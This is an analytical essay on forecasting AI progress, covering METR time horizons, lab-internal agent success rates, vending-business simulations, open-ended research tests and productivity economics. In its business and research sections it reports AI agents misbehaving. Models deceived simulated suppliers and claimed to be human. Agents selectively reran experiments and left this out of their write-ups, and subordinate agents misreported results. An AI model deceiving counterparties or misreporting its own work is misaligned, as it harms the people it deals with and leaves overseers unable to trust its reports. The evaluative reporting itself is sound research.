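| Each doubling takes | Months to the milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 16 | Around the start of 2028 |
| 10% less | 22 | Mid-2028 |
| The same | 32 | Mid-2029 |
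| 10% more | 49 | Late 2030 |
| 20% more | 75 | Late 2032 |

With r = 0.9, the total can never exceed 36 months, however many doublings the milestone requires, so the horizon becomes infinite in 2029. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so this result is less absurd than it sounds. But the conclusion depends largely on the forecaster's choice of r.

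We can't determine r from past measurements. After 18 months, a curve with r = 0.9 would be about three times as high as one with r = 1, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of twelve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the changes to 2024, when the growth rate of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 90% and that of METR's horizon by 40%. But a single increase in speed is different from continuous acceleration, because r returns to 1 after the increase.

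In 2025, the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A forum user, β-redex, replied that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Another user noted that the scenario had SWE-bench scores at 85% by the end of August, when the best score was 75%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

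A trend fitted to past data can also understate progress. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

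The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

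METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

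nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running forum thread, offers a different explanation in a comment on METR's report. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change then, but a similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. On this reading, the faster pace is another single step, and nobody should expect it to keep doubling.

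We can't tell from the shape of the data which of these explanations is right. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the Mythos jump could be temporary if Anthropic used unusually large amounts of compute for it, and that Anthropic's internal scores may be higher than independent ones. METR's finding about compute is evidence against the first suggestion, and its index of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with the second.

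Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if METR is right about the cause, researchers must be working about ten times as fast. Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

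That roughly matches the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. But such reports deserve little weight, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the squaring step, which assumes a particular relation between labour and experiments.

Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. But METR's horizon series shows no comparable jump. The doubling time since 2024 was about three months in the January figures and about 3.6 months in the November figures, although the tasks differ. A forecaster who already uses the 3.6-month doubling time should not halve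 it again because of the Anthropic finding, since that figure partly reflects Anthropic's recent models.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Records of employees using agents for their own work are a much better guide to real work than tests are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described such records for the company's research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure and manage projects. Staff chose which tasks to give to coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

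OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew the success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear. The reported success rate is 30/65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The classifier's estimates of human time also add error, because nobody timed a person doing the same tasks.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of the data, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but an agent can do some tasks of that length without being able to do most of them.

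A second report followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates, which it describes as the share finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these success rates into rough time horizons if we treat every task in a group as having the group's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success rates increased proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve relating success to task length. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they require extending that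 curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table.

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If staff delegated equal numbers of each, the average success rate would be 52%. If they shifted to 70% checks and 30% inference coding, it would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

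OpenAI's researchers evidently still find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, and in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. But interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, even though the use of coding tools and the lines of code changed grew enormously. Chen and Stratton found a similar pattern in the firms they studied, where faster coding moved the delay to a later stage. Grendel1209 takes the near-levelling in experiments as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, reasoning that OpenAI's models are not far behind and should have produced a similar acceleration.

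Google's account is more cautious. *Gemini 4 Argon*, its October 2026 safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components of the research with people still involved. Naam interprets Google's success data for real tasks as implying an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes.

### Naam's comparison and the replies to it

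*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the company records with the projections. Naam made the projections by converting models' ECI scores into METR horizons at 80% success. The table shows how many times longer the projected horizons are than those in the records.

| Projection | Compared with OpenAI's record | Compared with Google's record |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the same model's ECI score | 33 times | 41 times |
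| *AI 2027* | 111 times | 114 times |
| Best model on 1 September 2026, converted from ECI | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row corresponds to a projected horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and by 177 gives the nine minutes for Google. The 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's two published groups.

The conversion from ECI to horizon is imprecise. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's version of the index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. METR's horizon has doubled about four times a year since 2024, so one doubling corresponds to about 3.7 points. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range of almost seven points. That amounts to a factor of about 3.6 in the horizon, before allowing for any error in the conversion.

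METR's own estimates provide a check that doesn't use the index. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and 80% horizons have usually been a quarter to a sixth as long, which would put its 80% horizon at 7 to 10 hours. If Naam used the same 12 minutes throughout, the 33-fold ratio implies a projected horizon of 6.6 hours, close to that range. The 26.7-hour figure looks three or four times too long, at least for OpenAI's model. The smaller ratios in the first row are therefore more credible.

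The gap also depends on the success rate used. At 50%, the gap is about 18-fold (40 hours versus 2.2 hours). Naam prefers 80%, which is closer to what an employer needs, but a few bad tasks can badly distort the 80% figure.

One objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks may be impossible. An employee may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use a system it can't access. If 20% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%. Success rates on the feasible tasks would then be 57.5% and 43.8% for the two groups, and the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. The gap between that horizon and 6.6 hours would shrink from about 24-fold to 9-fold. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

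Changes in what researchers delegate to agents make the trend in success rates harder to interpret than the level. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so the higher success rates could reflect better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the improvement, if researchers who see agents succeed at easy four-hour tasks start giving them hard ones.

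Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. The Rundown AI also reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. A lead in model quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean an 18-month lead.

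A difference in whose time is measured may matter more than any of these objections. METR's human times come from newcomers, who were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long one of the company's own researchers would take, a two-hour task in OpenAI's records could count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. That could account for much or even all of the 18-fold gap at 50% success. The gap would then not be evidence that METR's tests exaggerate what models can do, but a forecaster who applied their results to experienced employees would still overestimate the length of task that models can complete.

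Whether the gap is widening is still uncertain. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon hardly grew between March and October, so the gap widened almost as fast as the test horizons rose. At 50%, the internal horizon doubled every five months, and at that rate the gap would take about 13 months to double. At the 50% trend, the internal horizon would need 6.2 doublings to grow from 2.2 hours to 167, or 31 months from October 2026, so agents would complete half of OpenAI's month-long research tasks around the middle of 2029. That is about two years after METR's tests would show a month-long horizon at the recent rate. The estimate is based on two groups of tasks at two dates, and the tasks were changing.

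## Running a business or a research project: tests of sustained autonomy

OpenAI's staff intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed, so the company's records are poor evidence of how agents would perform if left alone for weeks. Some researchers have tested this more directly by giving AI systems a shop to run or a scientific question to answer.

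Even a very long programming task can leave out much of what makes running a business or a research project hard. When an agent speeds up a program that tests trading strategies, nobody else is involved, and the program changes only when the agent changes it. A quick run shows whether a change helped, and the agent can undo it if it didn't. By contrast, when a shopkeeper orders 300 ice creams at the end of August, the weather may turn or the supplier may deliver late, and the shopkeeper may not find out for weeks that the order was too large. By then the money can't be used to buy the soup that customers now want. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a test of sustained autonomy, notes that evaluations of shopping and service agents typically end with a finished task or transaction, while a seller's decisions go on affecting stock and cash.

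### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing a 100-step job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For a 1,000-step job, the chance is about one in 23,000. People make mistakes too, but they can run a shop for a year because a single mistake doesn't usually ruin the business.

People manage because they notice most of their mistakes and repair them. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors in time, its chance of completing n steps is

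[1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of errors helps exactly as much as making 90% fewer. A forecaster who knows only how often an agent makes errors will therefore be too pessimistic about long jobs if the agent is good at repairing them.

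The formula still assumes that errors are independent, but they often share a cause. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it misinterprets how deliveries work and gets 10% of its steps wrong. It gets 99% of steps right overall, yet it finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. Such a mistake is also less likely to be repaired, because an agent acting on the false assumption that its goods have arrived will interpret everything else in light of it. Success on single steps is therefore a poor guide to success on a long job, which can only be measured by running the whole job.

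### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) test sustained autonomy in *Vending-Bench* with a job whose steps are all easy. Their company, Andon Labs, builds tests of AI agents in business. The agent starts with $500 and a 12-slot vending machine, and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up wholesalers on the web and emails them orders, and a language model writes their replies. When the goods arrive a few days later, the agent tells a second AI agent, which stands in for a person at the machine, to fill it, set prices or collect the cash. A formula calculates how much customers buy from the price, the weather, the month and the day of the week. Each action moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes its cash, the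 money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the same task for five hours, with no preparation, finished with $844. But Claude increased its net worth in only three of the five runs. The other two ended near or below the starting $500, and in the worst one Claude sold nothing. The three good runs must therefore have averaged about $3,400, so the overall average is a poor guide to how a single run will go.

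Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed, on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, that the goods had already come, although they might arrive later in the day. It sent the second agent to fill the machine and got an error message. A person would have waited or checked the stock again that evening. In one run, Claude decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. After a similar mistake, OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its actions in words instead of carrying them out, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action over goods that the supplier had sent. Some runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that an old email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine,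 and it started selling again.

These errors share a cause, and the failure to repair them did far more damage than the original mistake. Running out of memory does not seem to explain the errors. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, though they could also keep notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after this window filled, and across nine models the date when sales stopped was almost unrelated to the date when the window filled (a correlation of 0.167). Nine models is a small sample, but agents with a larger window did no better.

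Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* also reported four games in which three of the models ran competing machines at the same location.

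| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not in these games |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not in these games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The best models now turn $500 into thirty times as much, so they keep the business going far better than the models of early 2025. Whether they outperform people depends on the human baseline. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result, but nobody has tested this by playing through the full year. The $844 result in the original test came from a person who was new to the task. A forecaster could use the $63,000 estimate to argue that AI is far behind people, or the $844 result to argue that it overtook them in 2025.

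The balance also counts money that a real business might have to give back. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories for negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier could sue or warn other suppliers after the one year that the simulation covers. Profit in the simulation therefore overstates how well the models would run a company, though it still shows whether they can keep track of one.

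### Project Vend and other real businesses

In 2025, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small, real shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* identifies the first shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one that did best in the simulation. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But it lost money over time, at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but thought that better instructions and models could fix most of the faults.

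Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models, gave Claudius software for tracking customers, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic's charts, reproduced in MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026), show that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. The Decoder adds that people could still manipulate Claudius and that it still ran into legal trouble.

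The simulation predicted some of what happened in the real shop quite well. In both, Claude handled routine purchasing competently but sometimes behaved in strange ways that a human shopkeeper would not, and performance improved as newer models came out. The simulation predicted financial results much less accurately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its starting capital on average in the simulation, but a newer Claude lost money in a real shop a few months later.

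The most likely reason is that the customers differed. In the original simulation, a formula reduced sales as prices rose, whereas Anthropic's employees could also ask for discounts, and did so for fun. Most shoppers don't try to trick a shop, but a business open to the public meets some who do. Version 2 of the simulation adds difficult suppliers and refund claims, partly because of such experience, so its scores should be closer to results in practice. Nobody has yet published a comparison of many models in both the simulation and a real business, which a proper test of predictive validity would require.

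Project Vend can't show how much of the later improvement came from the models, because Anthropic also changed the software, the instructions and the number of shops, and says the two phases had no clean boundary. People also helped run the real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines for which AI agents make all the business decisions, but the company's staff may restock the machines for a fee.

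Starting a business may be harder than running one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results, published in December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money, so an agent that spent nothing would have ranked first. One business that sold programmes for funerals made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little on advertising.

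These losses are weak evidence about AI's ability to run a business. Most new companies lose money in their first three days, whoever runs them, and the test had no human competitors. The result does show how much a simulation can differ from a real market. In Vending-Bench, customers come to the machine if it has stock at a fair price, whereas anyone running a new website has to find customers.

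### Two tests of open-ended research

AI companies hope that agents will soon do AI research, and forecasts of the fastest economic growth depend on it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), improves a language model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method as a baseline to beat.

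On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and correcting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all, perhaps partly because Anthropic limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best. If a useless method scores 50 points on average and chance moves each run by about one point, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. A company that used such agents would need a researcher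 to check every claim, which would use up some of the time saved.

Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on an unacknowledged partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. No model matched the original paper's score, even with the answer available, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. The comparison is also harsh because SDPO is a human success that Epoch AI picked after the fact. Many human teams with the same computing budget would also have failed to invent something as good.

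In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used judges instead of a score. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra graphics processors for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

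They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing crashing computers and running hundreds of experiments. The team stepped in only to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. On five occasions a subordinate agent misreported its results, and the agent in charge caught the mistake every time. Simple calculations that compound the chance of error at each step are too pessimistic because they leave out this kind of correction.

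Neither agent corrected the overall direction of its project. Both began with ideas that the authors found sensible and close to their own. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small artificial datasets, discarded them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining 110 arguing that no good detector of that kind existed, which one author called "proof by example". The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms were much the same as the authors'. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

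To see whether a better scaffold would help, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The model failed in nearly the same ways, except that it overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report similar trouble with a different system. Three of its four attempts to produce a paper failed along the way, and the fourth was accepted at a new conference that required AI systems as first authors.

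The grading was open to bias, because the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also disclose that some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the agents' own reviewers also rejected the papers, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, so bias probably did not change the verdicts.

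### Open problems solved, papers rejected

Meanwhile, AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The results differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues tested older models, but probably mostly because the tasks differ in how easily one can tell success from failure.

A program can check a fully written-out proof line by line. An AI system can therefore make thousands of attempts and easily discard the bad ones. If each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of being correct, then 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one correct proof 99% of the time. The problem is also already defined, and mathematicians agreed long ago that it was worth solving.

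Research papers have no such checker. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 papers, of which one is good, and a reviewer approves 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. The reviewer will approve about 100 bad papers and probably the good one, so an approved paper has less than a 1% chance of being good. Human reviewers are also too unreliable to avoid this problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same submissions, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by another. The same difficulty affects training, because developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof but not for a well-chosen research question. This is consistent with the results of METR's judgement tasks, in which the best models' designs for new evaluations were at best borderline.

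Agents do well on AI research tasks that can be scored automatically. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models looked for faster ways to train a small language model, in 153 runs that lasted up to eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list work by the same company in which agents beat the human record on such a task. So the obstacle can't be AI research itself or the length of the job.

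Epoch AI's test is a harder case for this explanation, because its agents also had a score to improve and still failed. But each try took a long training run, so the agents could make only a few, and luck could make a useless method look good. A proof checker, by contrast, needs very little compute and gives the same answer every time. Running a shop is more like Epoch AI's test. Profit is easy to measure, but it arrives late and depends partly on luck, and nobody can repeat the same month many times.

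### What a handful of runs can show

Each of these tests takes days and can cost thousands of dollars, so researchers run few of them. Kirgis and colleagues did five runs, including two pilots, and none produced an acceptable paper. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time would fail five times in a row about once in 3,000 tries, while one that succeeded 30% of the time would do so about once in six. The five runs therefore rule out an agent that does such research reliably, but not one that succeeds occasionally.

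Even that calculation treats the runs as independent, although they covered only two questions and four of the runs used the same model. The authors graded only the two main runs, and two failures out of two are compatible with a success rate as high as 78% by the usual statistical standard. The logs are stronger evidence than the count, since they show the agents giving up good ideas for the same bad reasons each time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* announces regular repeats of the test, which would show how fast this behavior is changing.

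The business simulations have the same limitation when they rank models. On the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard from Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by $245, but the stated error margins are $2,094 and $1,181, so the gap is too small to rank them. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is more convincing, but if the margins are standard errors, it is only 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

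Rare disasters are the hardest failures to measure with these tests. If an agent ruins the business in one run out of 20, there is a 77% chance that five runs will all avoid that failure. A company that put the agent in charge of 100 shops should expect about five to collapse.

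## How economic forecasts use measures of AI capability

No test of AI produces a figure for national output. Economists who want one usually start from costs. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs in an economy and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.6% less labour and capital. Its total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, has then risen by about 0.6%. Adding up the savings on every task that AI affects gives

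TFP gain = share of the economy in affected tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving

Economists know this rule as Hulten's theorem. It is accurate for small savings and only approximate for large ones.

### One formula, two forecasts

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of the economy and that firms could profitably automate 23% of them within ten years. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value they add, so their total cost would fall by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. The forecast is therefore

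0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%

over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used larger numbers in the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page updated in November 2026, sets out the two groups of inputs. The last column of the table here shows what a benchmark could contribute.

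| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | What a benchmark could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | Whether AI can do the task |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | How often AI succeeds, and at what running cost |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | Speed and quality, if the test also records checking time |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | Nothing |
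| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 | |

The two forecasts use the same economics, so the tenfold difference between them comes entirely from their inputs, though no single input differs by more than a factor of three. The largest difference is in the estimate of how much work is exposed to AI.

### Ratings, trials and usage in place of benchmarks

Benchmarks could inform three of the four inputs, but the forecasters used other sources. Acemoglu based the 20% on ratings of task exposure, which are judgements about what tasks AI could do or speed up. The 23% came from a study of computer vision that estimated how many visual tasks would be cheaper to automate than to leave to people. The 27% is an average from experiments in which people used AI for writing and customer support.

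The most widely used exposure ratings are by Eloundou and colleagues (described in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). People and ChatGPT separately rate tasks from their descriptions in the O*NET catalogue. A task is directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and indirectly exposed if halving the time would require additional software built around the model. One common version of the score gives indirectly exposed tasks half weight, so an occupation with ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four indirectly exposed, has an exposure of (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 40%.

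Exposure ratings cover every occupation, which no benchmark does. But the raters never watched an AI attempt the tasks, and their scores do not change when a better model comes out. Models went from answering 39% of GPQA-Diamond's science questions correctly to nearly 88%, while Acemoglu's 20% figure did not change. The ratings also provide little information about jobs. When Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030, the answers showed no relationship to exposure. Demand for an occupation depends on much besides AI, so this result does not show that the ratings are wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that exposed jobs will disappear.

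A benchmark score could help to estimate the 23% in Acemoglu's forecast, but it can't simply replace that figure. The 23% is the share of exposed tasks for which automation pays, after the cost of installing and running it. A firm may decline to automate a task that AI does well because the task comes up only twice a year. On GDPval, experts judged GPT-5.5's documents at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons. Putting 84.9% in place of 23% would raise the forecast from 0.66% to about 2.5% without accounting for the cost of automation.

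### Why better AI need not raise output in proportion

Tasks also depend on one another. A builder can't finish twice as many houses because the architect draws twice as fast. Economists call such tasks complements. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, a low value that makes them poor replacements for one another. Their equation for productivity then reduces to

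productivity with AI / productivity without AI = 1 / [1 − s(1 − 1/√g)]²

Here s is the share of all costs spent on work that involves AI, and g is how many times more productive AI makes that work. In the middle of the three scenarios, s is 7.2% and g is 1.57. The table keeps s fixed and increases g.

| Productivity of the work AI takes part in | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|
| 1.57 times higher | 3.0% |
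| 10 times higher | 10.6% |
| 100 times higher | 14.3% |
| Unlimited | 16.1% |

The gains level off because automated work becomes so cheap that further improvement saves almost nothing. At 100 times the productivity, it makes up only 0.8% of costs, and most spending goes to whatever AI has not made cheaper. Doubling the amount of work AI takes part in, without improving how well it does that work, would roughly double the first gain, to 6.1%. Higher scores on tasks AI already does well are therefore worth much less to the economy than success on tasks it could not do before.

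This result depends on the elasticity, and Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of it range from below one to above one. If it is above one, buyers shift their spending towards automated work as its price falls, and better AI keeps adding to output.

Physical work sets a harder limit on how much AI can raise output. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors of how much research output could rise if AI did everything that requires no physical activity. The increase could be as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. If physical work takes a fixed share of the effort and AI can't speed it up, output can rise at most by a factor of one divided by that share. On that simple assumption, a 15-fold limit corresponds to about 7% physical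 work, and a three- or fourfold limit to about 25–33%.

Somebody also has to check what AI produces, which limited the time saved on GDPval's documents. Using more AI to do the checking does not always help. EconoTimes describes projects that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, carried out with Claude Fable 5.2. The AI systems used as critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes, but none of them assessed whether the work as a whole was too long, repetitive or dull, so Mollick had to judge that himself.

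### Competent at tasks, or able to run a firm

Firms often have to reorganise before they benefit much from faster work. Software firms, for example, found that code review held up the extra code. The economist Alex Imas and co-authors therefore distinguish two thresholds for AI, according to a summary of their argument in EconoTimes.

Imas and co-authors describe two thresholds for AI. AI crosses the first when it becomes competent at individual tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics. Wages and prices then change gradually, and people and AI divide the work differently, but industries keep roughly their present structure. The second is a critical level of coordination among AI agents within a firm. Large firms spend a great deal on managers and meetings to keep thousands of people working towards the same goal, and this cost limits how far a successful firm can grow. If agents could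 coordinate cheaply, the best firm in an industry might expand very quickly. Imas and co-authors argue that employment, wages and market concentration could then change abruptly.

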